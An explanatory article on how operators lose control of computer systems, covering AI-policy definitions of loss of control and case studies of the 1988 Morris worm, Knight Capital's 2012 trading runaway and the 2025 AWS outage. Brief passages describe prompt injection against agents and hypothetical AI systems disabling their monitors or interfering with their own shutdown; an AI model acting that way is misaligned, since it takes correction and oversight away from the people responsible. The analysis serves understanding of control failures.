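# How people lose control of computer systems through ordinary software failure, and what advanced AI adds

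## What control of a computer means, and how it is lost

Loss of control, in computing, means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it when they need to. This happened to operators, the people or organisations that run a system and should be able to stop it, long before modern artificial intelligence. The well-documented cases range from a self-copying program in 1988 to cloud outages in 2025, and most were caused by programming errors, break-ins, or security measures that locked out the owners too. Some later cases involve AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Governments and AI developers now also use "loss of control" to name a risk from AI, usually in a much narrower sense. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI creates a new way to lose control or makes the existing problem develop faster.

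### Knowing, changing, stopping

Controlling a computer means being able to know what it is doing, change what it does, and stop it. A person can lose one of these abilities and still have the others.

A mail-order company keeps its orders on a server, a computer that runs continuously and does work for other computers. Every hour, the server runs a scheduled job (a program that starts automatically at set times) to delete the orders that customers have cancelled. The contractor who wrote the job made a mistake, so it also deletes any order whose status field is empty, which includes every order placed by phone. A mistake like this, which makes a program do something its makers did not intend, is a *bug*. One administrator looks after the server.

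Suppose she lacks only knowledge. After each run, the job logs only the word "completed", whether it has deleted three orders or three hundred. She could repair the job or switch it off within minutes, but she has no reason to do either until customers call to ask where their parcels are.

Now suppose she sees the deletions at once but cannot change the job, because the contractor has left with the only readable copy of the program. She can only let it keep running with the fault or switch it off. If she switches it off, the cancelled orders stay on the list and the warehouse ships them.

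The ability to stop a system can fail while the other two remain intact. This time she has a corrected version ready for two o'clock, but the one o'clock run is still working through a long backlog with the old instructions in memory. The contractor built the job to ignore stop commands during a run so that it would never leave a record half-written. The server is in a locked data centre across town, so she cannot unplug it either, and she watches orders disappear for forty minutes.

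*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. Each step can fail while the others work. A truck driver with the sun in his eyes cannot sense the road. A drunk driver may see an obstacle but fail to decide to avoid it, and a sober driver without brakes can decide to stop but be unable to. Knowing what a computer system is doing belongs to the sensing step, while changing it and stopping it are both interventions. These two interventions deserve separate names because people may still be able to stop a system when nobody yet understands a fault well enough to correct it.

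Safety engineers divide the control loop a little differently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies four of their questions to companies that develop AI, and all four also apply to the administrator. She may have accurate information and still give a harmful command, such as switching off the wrong job. She may give a harmful command because her information is late or false. She may give the right command, but it never arrives because the network is down. Or the command may arrive and have no effect, as with the job that doesn't respond to commands in mid-run.

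*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method behind those questions treats accidents in general as losses of control. A human or mechanical controller keeps a system within safety limits, and loses control when the system leaves those limits. Control can therefore be lost without any part breaking. The deletion rule was a mistake, but the log, the rule about stop commands and the lock on the data centre door all worked as their designers intended.

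Control also depends on speed. Chin and colleagues use the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which holds that a system needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it. Their example is a thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year. The room will be cold even if the heater is powerful enough for any blizzard. An administrator who reads her log on Monday mornings has much the same problem with an hourly job, which runs 168 times between readings. This is why the definition of loss of control includes the words "when they need to".

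### Errors, intruders and lockouts

The simplest cause of losing control is an error, such as a bug in the program, or a wrong setting or mistyped command by the people who run it.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. Many vulnerabilities are bugs that somebody has learned to exploit. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for engineers who write internet standards, also includes weaknesses in a system's design and in the way people operate and manage it, so a password on a sticky note counts as well as a flaw in the code. The definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers accidents too, because it includes weaknesses that a threat may trigger without exploiting them.

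The usual remedy is a *patch*, a change to a program that repairs a bug or closes a vulnerability. NIST describes patching as preventive maintenance and a cost of doing business, and says that business and technology managers often disagree about the value of patching. Because a patch protects only the machines that have it installed, that disagreement can leave a well-known weakness open for a long time.

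An intruder who gets into the company's server and changes the administrator's password takes all three abilities from her at once. Shirey calls this *usurpation*, meaning that an unauthorised party controls the system's functions. In a sense the server is still under control, but the intruder now holds that control. Chin and colleagues say more generally that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The company may lose control of its server and still keep its business going with paper and telephones.

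Sometimes the intruder is a program. A *worm* copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A *virus*, in Shirey's definition, inserts itself into another program and runs only when that program runs. The difference matters for control because a worm can keep spreading without its author's involvement, and the author may have no way to stop it.

Owners can also lock themselves out by *hardening* a system, which means making it more difficult to break into. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Hardening* (2025) lists the typical measures: disabling unnecessary services, requiring strong proof of identity, installing patches, and setting up firewalls, which filter network traffic. In a wider sense, the word covers changes that make a system more difficult to alter or interrupt, such as the contractor's rule about stop commands. Many of these measures close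 a route into the machine that the owner may later need. Suppose the administrator hardens her server by requiring a one-time code at every login, and runs the program that issues the codes on the same server. If that program crashes, she cannot log in to restart it.

A *kill switch* is any mechanism for stopping a system quickly, whether in software, on the network or by cutting the power. It has the same difficulty, because a switch that anyone can reach is a vulnerability, but putting it behind a login makes it useless when the login fails.

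### What AI policy means by the term

An *AI model* is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, without a programmer writing out each step. A *general-purpose* model can handle many kinds of task. An *AI agent* is a program that uses such a model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. It might read a complaint about missing phone orders, find the faulty line of code, edit it, run the tests and install the result. In the mail-order company, an agent could therefore replace the scheduled job or the administrator. Barrett and colleagues note that AI can be the thing under control, the controller, or both.

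The ordinary causes also apply to agents. An outsider can make an agent act against its user by hiding instructions in a web page the agent will read, a technique researchers call *prompt injection*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, describes it as particularly difficult to defend against because the instructions arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. To limit the damage an agent can do, developers often run it in a *sandbox*, which NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes as a restricted environment that lets a program reach only the resources it is authorised to use. Software usually enforces these restrictions too, and it can have bugs and vulnerabilities of its own.

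Policy documents on AI mostly reserve "loss of control" for something more serious than a runaway job. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND use the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They consider safeguards such as firewalls and malware detection essential but perhaps insufficient, because an AI system might gain control of significant resources before anyone detected the problem.

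The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an agenda that scientists from companies, universities and governments drew up in 2025 and revised in 2026. It describes loss of control as advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". It lists three requirements for such a scenario: the AI must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The report's definition deliberately excludes the unintended behaviour of present-day systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it is narrow, on the ground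 that catastrophic cases need a different kind of emergency response.

Other definitions are closer to everyday usage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers changing and stopping a system but leaves knowledge of the system implicit, and Stix and colleagues point out that the loss need not be irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. On a plain reading, an AI system merely departing from its operators' rules would count as a loss of control.

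Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature, and definitions from older fields did not help. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, in the car industry that a vehicle is turning away from the driver's course, and in cybersecurity that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data. They propose grading cases by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A *deviation* causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in their example of human extinction.

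If the deletion job had been an AI agent, the vanished phone orders would have counted as a deviation. Planners who prepare for catastrophes have good reason to prefer the narrow definitions, but those definitions are nearly useless for learning from past failures because they exclude almost every failure that somebody managed to end. The two scales are more helpful because they allow a worm or a faulty trading program to be compared with an AI agent.

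### Active and passive loss

AI researchers also distinguish between *active* loss of control, in which the system undermines control, for instance by disabling the program that monitors it, and *passive* loss, in which people stop exercising control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how passive loss happens through delegation. Organisations hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because they trust the results, and the decisions grow so complex or opaque that effective oversight becomes impractical. The Singapore Consensus covers both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its chapter on loss of control to the active kind. Uuk and colleagues also confine their paper to active loss, and argue that it is harder to recover from a system that resists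 correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

Passive loss can happen without advanced technology. The administrator might have checked every deletion in her first year, found nothing wrong, and taken on other duties; five years later, nobody in the company remembers what the job deletes. Active loss doesn't require a machine with its own aims either. Uuk and colleagues include behaviour that comes from deliberate design, and a person can design ordinary software to resist removal.

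The contractor's job fits neither category well. It defeats the administrator's stop command, but nobody built it to escape oversight, and in a normal week the same rule protects the company's records. Because such cases are common in conventional computing, a comparison with AI needs a broader question than "active or passive?" The broader question is the third of the five below.

### Five questions for every case

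1. **What was lost, and by whom?** The answer may be knowing, changing, stopping or some combination. A program's author, the operator of the machine it runs on and the operator's customers may each have lost something different.
2. **What caused the loss?** Errors, intruders and lockouts can occur together, as when a bug in a security product shuts out the people who installed it.
3. **Did anything in the system work to prolong the loss?** A rule that protects half-written records belongs here, and so do an automatic restart, defences that a criminal has written into a worm, and an AI model that interferes with its own shutdown. Whether anyone intended the effect is a further matter to establish in each case.
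4. **What ended it?** It might be a patch, a kill switch or a person with a key to the data centre. Some programs simply run out of things to do, in which case the operator never regained control at all.
5. **How long did it last, and at what cost?** These correspond roughly to persistence and severity, and they can diverge widely: the forty minutes of the one o'clock run could cost the company more than a year of unread logs.

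## The Morris worm of 1988: a program its author could not stop

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers in universities, companies and government laboratories. Within hours, machines across the United States had slowed severely or crashed. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls this the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The worm destroyed no files and leaked no data. It overloaded machines by running too many copies of itself on each one, although Morris had written a check to prevent that.

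According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld Morris's conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak security on computer networks was. He intended the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) warned against inferring any motive from the code, but he also said it contained no instructions for doing explicit damage.

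### Four ways in

The worm ran on only two kinds of computer, Sun-3 workstations and VAX machines, and only under versions of the Unix operating system that came from the University of California, Berkeley. It had four ways of getting into them:

- **Sendmail**, the program that delivered email, had a debugging option for testers. With the option on, a sender could put a set of commands where the recipient's name belonged, and the receiving machine would run them. Many vendors and administrators left it on.
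- **Finger**, a program that gave out information about a machine's users, set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The surplus overwrote the record of which instruction should run next, so the machine began running code hidden in the request.
- **Passwords** often fell to guessing. The worm tried each user's name, the name backwards, a list of 432 words and finally the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that this broke more than half of their passwords.
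- **Trusted logins** let users move between machines without typing a password. The worm read the lists of trusted machines and tried each one.

The first two were bugs, and the other two were habits and conveniences that people had chosen.

Morris also made the worm hard to find. It ran under the name of Unix's ordinary command interpreter, deleted its own files once it was in memory, and replaced itself with a fresh process about every three minutes, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an MIT analysis (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989).

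The earliest traces of the worm date from about 5 p.m. Eastern time. By 9 p.m. it had reached Stanford, and by midnight Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes what happened to the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. Its *load average*, the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. A load above 20 slowed the machine drastically.

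| Minutes after infection | Utah's main machine |
|---|---|
| 32 | Load reaches 5 |
| 52 | Load reaches 7 |
| 72 | Load reaches 16 |
| 77 | 100 processes running, the maximum; machine unusable |
| 91 | Jeff Forys, at Utah, kills off the worms |
| 112 | Load reaches 27 |
| 120 | Forys shuts the machine down |
| 152 | Load reaches 37, although Forys is killing worms continuously |

Shutting down a computer stopped any copy of the worm running on it. Computers were usually shut down every week or two, and Morris expected this to keep copies from piling up. But at Utah, neighbouring machines reinfected restarted computers within minutes.

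### The one-in-seven rule

The check against multiple copies went roughly like this:

1. A new copy started up on a machine and tried to infect at least one other machine.
2. It then tried to connect to a fixed port (a numbered channel for communication between programs) on its own machine, where any earlier copy would be listening.
3. If an earlier copy answered, the two exchanged agreed numbers to confirm that both were the worm, and then random numbers that worked as a coin toss. The loser had to quit.
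4. The loser first went on attacking other machines and guessing passwords for a while.

An administrator could have made arriving copies quit by writing a small program that listened on the port and gave the right answers. The Second Circuit found that Morris had foreseen this trick and, to defeat it, programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

The people who analyzed the program describe the rule differently. In Eichin and Rochlis's account, a new copy had a one-in-seven chance of never testing for another copy. Spafford says one worm in seven became "immortal". Seeley found the same rule and guessed that it was a precaution in case an earlier copy had frozen.

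In the court's version, every seventh copy that received a "yes" ignored it, whereas in the code, copies were chosen at random and skipped the question entirely. The court also says the question came before the worm copied itself, but the new copy was already running by then. The analysts worked from the program, so they are the better guide to what it did, while the court had the trial evidence about why Morris wrote it that way.

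On average, both versions let the same share of arriving copies stay. But a copy that skipped the check also never listened for later arrivals, so it could never lose a coin toss to one, and only a person or a shutdown could remove it.

### Why one in seven was too many

Suppose a machine already holds one copy that answers the check properly, and new copies reach it *k* more times. Each arrival has a 1/7 chance of staying regardless, so if the rest of the check works perfectly,

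expected extra copies = *k* × 1/7 = *k*/7.

After *k* arrivals, the chance of at least one extra copy is 1 − (6/7)^*k*, which passes 50 percent at the fifth arrival and 95 percent at the twentieth.

This looks harmless if arrivals are rare. If the worm arrives twice a day on a machine that someone restarts once a week, its 14 arrivals leave an average of two extra copies before the restart clears them. Few people would notice two small background programs.

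The real traffic was much heavier. According to Spafford, one physics department machine in Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it through finger between midnight and 7:30 that first night, all from machines at Cornell. These attempts may not all have succeeded, but they show how often the worm could reach a single host. With *k* = 225, the rule leaves about 32 extra copies by 7:30. A week at the same rate would leave 720, and these machines could fail at 100 processes.

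Morris underestimated *k* partly because *k* depended on the worm itself. Every copy that stayed also tried to infect other machines. If it reached *m* machines that already had the worm, it left an average of *m*/7 more copies that would never check. These extra copies die out over the generations if *m* is below seven, but each generation is larger than the last if *m* is above seven. At SRI, a research institute, staff shut down over 120 machines in one centre and found between a third and a half of them infected. A copy that reached 40 infected neighbours would leave nearly six more unremovable copies behind. To keep the numbers down there, Morris would have had to let no more than one copy in 40 skip the check, and an even smaller share on a larger network.

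Each copy kept a list of machines it had already infected so that it wouldn't return to them. But Seeley found that new copies started without their parent's list, so they attacked the parent's machine and each other's. Any copy that survived for 12 hours wiped its list and began again.

The figure of *k*/7 is also a minimum, because the rest of the check sometimes failed. When several copies started within a few seconds of each other, most of them failed to find a listener and kept running indefinitely. On a busy machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, and the new copy then ran as if it were the only one. Each extra copy slowed the machine, which made further timeouts more likely.

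The analysts weigh these faults differently. Spafford considers the one-in-seven rule the likely primary cause of the overload, Seeley calls it one of several causes, and Eichin and Rochlis give more space to the timing errors. The Utah log suggests that the other faults mattered a good deal. Filling 100 process slots through the rule alone would have taken about 700 arrivals in 77 minutes, or nine a minute. That seems too many, even if ordinary programs were using some of the slots.

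### What Morris could no longer do

Morris soon discovered that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned, but he could not correct or stop it. Spafford found no mechanism in the code for halting the spread, and unlike some later worms, this one had no channel through which Morris could send new instructions. He also had incomplete information about it. One routine was supposed to make about one copy in fifteen send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, perhaps so that Morris could track the worm, or perhaps to throw suspicion on Berkeley, but because of a bug it never sent anything.

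The worm's check for other copies was the closest thing it had to a kill switch. Anyone who knew the right answers, as Morris did, could have used the check to make most new copies quit. Because administrators could use it too, Morris treated it as a vulnerability and deliberately weakened it. In the wide sense of the term, he was hardening the worm, as a defender would harden a system against intruders.

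The rule did its harm in combination with the misjudged number. Without the rule, more of the surplus copies would eventually have quit, so heavy traffic would have mattered less. If the exception had been much rarer, the worm would still have resisted fake answers and might have gone unnoticed. Together, the rule and the number caused both the machines' owners and Morris to lose control at the same time. Several parts of the program did malfunction, but this loss of control would have been possible without any malfunction.

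The mistake also helped the victims. Eichin and Rochlis point out that people noticed the worm and fought back because reinfection had overloaded their machines. Experts told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks.

### A warning fifty hours late

When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for people who worked on the internet's protocols. He warned that a virus might be loose and gave three steps for keeping it out. One was to repair finger, which, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody else had yet identified as a way in.

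The advice was sound, but it reached MIT's Project Athena, a campus computing service, at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about fifty hours later. The Second Circuit attributes the delay to a clogged network. Seeley says more specifically that the message got stuck at a mail relay that its operators had shut down to combat the worm.

Many sites had done something similar. When administrators learned that the worm travelled through sendmail, they often reacted by turning off mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still get in by other routes, while warnings and repairs could no longer reach that site or others that relied on it to pass mail along. Disconnecting a machine from the network completely did stop the worm, but it also blocked warnings and repairs.

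Faster delivery of his message would have helped, but it wouldn't have given Morris control of the worm again. He was anonymously asking strangers at hundreds of sites to alter their own machines in the middle of the night.

### How Berkeley and MIT ended the outbreak

Staff at Berkeley noticed the worm on Wednesday night and had worked out how it spread through sendmail before midnight Eastern time. Just before six on Thursday morning, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a sendmail patch. He also suggested renaming the compiler and linker, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The worm needed them to assemble itself on each new machine and looked for them by name, so renaming them also worked against routes that nobody at Berkeley understood yet.

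The flaw in finger took longer to fix. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out that attack at about eight in the morning and emailed a colleague, who didn't read the message for about 12 hours. At about six in the evening, Ron Hoffmann at MIT saw an attack coming from a machine whose sendmail was safe. The worm was running there under a user name that only the finger service used. His colleague Bill Sommerfeld found the unchecked request and wrote a harmless program to prove that the attack worked. MIT phoned Berkeley, and Bostic's group sent out repairs that night.

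Both teams also translated the worm's machine code back into a readable program. MIT finished at about five on Friday morning and Berkeley four hours later. Until then, nobody could be sure the worm wasn't altering files or waiting to do something worse. The two teams could swap code because neither university had cut its outside network connections. Much of the rest of the response depended on phone calls between people who already knew each other.

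GAO reports that most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening, and *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) says it was removed from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December. No organisation had been in charge of the response. Later that year, after another break-in, the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future incidents.

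### How many machines

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers began as a guess. On Thursday evening, MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Reporters applied the 10 percent to the whole internet and got 6,000. The summary of GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) repeats "up to 6,000", but the body of the report explains where the number came from and warns that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. It also cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network and arrived at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford estimated under 5 percent, or fewer than 3,000 computers, which fits that range better than 6,000 does.

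Estimates of the cost are even rougher. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore together reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time, so the low end must be too low if their figures are correct.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The Second Circuit held that the government only had to prove he meant to break in, and upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

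## Knight Capital in 2012 and Amazon's cloud in 2025: faults in automated systems

Morris could not stop his worm because it was running on other people's computers. The stock-trading firm Knight Capital and Amazon's cloud business had full authority over their own machines and faced no attacker, but both took far too long to bring a fault under control. Knight took 45 minutes in August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. Amazon took about fourteen and a half hours in October 2025, and thousands of websites and apps failed in the meantime.

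### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders from the firm's other software and sent them to the stock exchanges, often splitting a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The main public account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the findings of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

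The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

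Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

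The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when a Knight system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. SMARS sent out millions of child orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 per second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and now had to obtain.

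### Forty-five minutes of searching

Knight's staff had access to their system and knew early on that something was wrong, but they did not know which part of the system was at fault. They were able to remove software from seven servers in the middle of trading. Senior staff saw a large volume of unexplained positions at the opening, and according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, exchange officials noticed the strange trades and warned Knight that it was the source.

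Their tools were little help. The unwanted trades collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The main risk monitor showed positions but not the limits on them, and it lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's software had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but this information never reached SMARS.

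The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. They reasonably suspected that code because the trouble had started on its first day. But those seven servers had been working correctly. Without the new code, incoming orders with the flag started Power Peg there too.

Knight's staff could instead have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do this. Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted customer orders that were going through properly, which made the decision difficult to make in a hurry.

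An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to decide to. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Even if the early rate was a tenth of that, a connected limit would have stopped the orders before anyone had read an alert. Knight already had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

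Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by the engineer John Allspaw, cautions against treating the SEC's findings as a full explanation. The SEC's task was to list broken rules, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. They leave out why the technician believed all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had seen such emails before, why the engineers thought removing the code would help, and how Knight finally stopped the orders. Allspaw also points out that most engineers would first try going back to the last working version.

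Hindsight makes the missed server and the unread emails look much more obvious than they were at the time. The missing limit is harder to excuse, because a limit works whatever the cause of a runaway, and an SEC rule already required brokers to have limits that stopped orders automatically. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could run away in a similar way. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm's parent company had merged with a competitor in July 2013, three months before the settlement.

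### How Amazon's database lost its address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and software. Many customers use its database, DynamoDB, and much of AWS itself depends on it. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into a numeric address to connect to. The addresses behind DynamoDB's name change constantly as AWS adds and repairs equipment, so AWS uses software to update the DNS records.

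AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a program called the Planner, which regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate data centre zones so that updates continue if one zone fails.

On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors in the Northern Virginia region got in each other's way:

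1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that result was now out of date.
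4. The second Enactor had finished and was cleaning up, which meant deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan that the first had just put into use, and all the numeric addresses for DynamoDB went with it.

This kind of bug, in which the result depends on which of two programs acts first, is called a *race condition*. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's address in that region got an empty answer.

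Deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies of the Enactor, including the spares, from applying any further plan. The automation therefore could not repair the record, and engineers had to correct it by hand. They traced the outage to DNS after 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. They first had to repair some of their internal tools, which had also failed. This problem was more serious in Facebook's 2021 outage.

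Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team describes how much thought had gone into recovery in a talk automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Other AWS teams that need several programs to take turns usually coordinate them through DynamoDB. Howard's team built its own method on top of DNS so that the Enactors would still work if DynamoDB was down. The team had also given every record a long random identifier instead of a readable name because it expected only machines to read them. On the night of the outage, tired engineers had to read the identifiers, which slowed the repair.

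### Why the other services took until the afternoon

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but EC2, which rents out virtual computers, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. Customers could not start new virtual computers, though those already running worked normally.

EC2's management software keeps a *lease* on each physical server, a temporary record that it has to renew every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually ran out. When it came back, the software tried to set them all up again, but there were so many that requests expired before it could finish them, and the retries added to the queue. Suppose the software can set up 100 leases a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 300 in three minutes, but in a queue of 3,000, all but the first 500 requests expire and go to the back. If the software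 also spends time on expired requests, it may set up hardly any leases.

AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited new requests at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, but a second backlog had built up in the system that gives new virtual computers their network settings. Until 10:36, many new virtual computers started without a working connection.

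This disrupted the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many machines. An automatic health check takes faulty machines out of service, and it was now testing new machines before their network settings had arrived. Working machines failed the check and were removed, then passed the next check and were put back. The extra work overloaded the health check itself and triggered another safeguard, which withdrew capacity from whole data centre zones. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 by turning that safeguard off.

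Some customers also lost control of their own systems. Many could not sign in to the AWS control panel until 1:25 a.m. or open a support case until 2:40. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account details returned wrong data, so the site turned away legitimate users. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely Orosz lists failures at Signal, Slack, Zoom and the British tax authority's website, as well as problems for owners of an internet-connected mattress. One AWS data service did not recover for all its customers until 4:05 the next morning.

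### Faster than diagnosis

In both cases the software did its damage faster than people could find the cause. Amazon's engineers weren't slow, but they took longer to identify the source of their outage than Knight's whole incident lasted. Knight's losses grew by roughly $10 million a minute, so stopping SMARS at any point would have saved a great deal of money. At Amazon the record was empty at once, and switching off the Enactors a minute later would not have restored it. Delay still made the outage worse, because leases kept expiring while the engineers worked, and each expired lease made the later queue longer.

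A kill switch would therefore have helped Knight much more than Amazon's DynamoDB team, whose service had already stopped. Turning off automation did help with the load balancers, where automation that was still running caused the harm. After the outage, AWS prevented a repeat by turning off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

The faults spread because one part's output went straight into the next part without a pause or a check. At Knight, child orders left SMARS and became binding trades within moments. At Amazon, a missing address led to an expired lease, then a missing network setting, then a failed health check. Engineers ended up working on load balancers that had nothing wrong with them.

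### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sorts systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, there is little slack between one step and the next, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. His examples include:

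| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable interactions** | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Perrow argues that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inescapable, although they may be rare. At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together, each of which operators could have handled on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had been trained to do. Knight's engineers did much the same when they removed the new code. Perrow also warns that safety devices and backup components add new interactions. Amazon ran several Enactors for safety, which made it possible for them to collide.

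In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) calls an accident normal only if "everyone tries very hard to play safe". He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blames their managers. Knight's failure probably wouldn't qualify either, given the unconnected limit and the narrow response to the 2011 loss. Amazon's outage fits the definition better, although Orosz thinks the race condition was easy enough to foresee.

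*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies the theory to collapses like Knight's. Its argument, which draws on 189 interviews, is mainly about the market as a whole. Trading programs react to each other's orders, the fastest within millionths of a second, which leaves people little chance to intervene. This would explain why a mistake at one firm can disturb prices for everyone, but it does not make the mistake itself inevitable.

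*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) raises a serious objection to Perrow. It argues that if he were right, complex and tightly coupled industries would have more accidents than others, and they don't. Airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, while mining, which Perrow places low on his chart, has always been dangerous. The paper also classes chemical plants as manufacturing and counts them as evidence against Perrow. This is unfair, because he lists them separately among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

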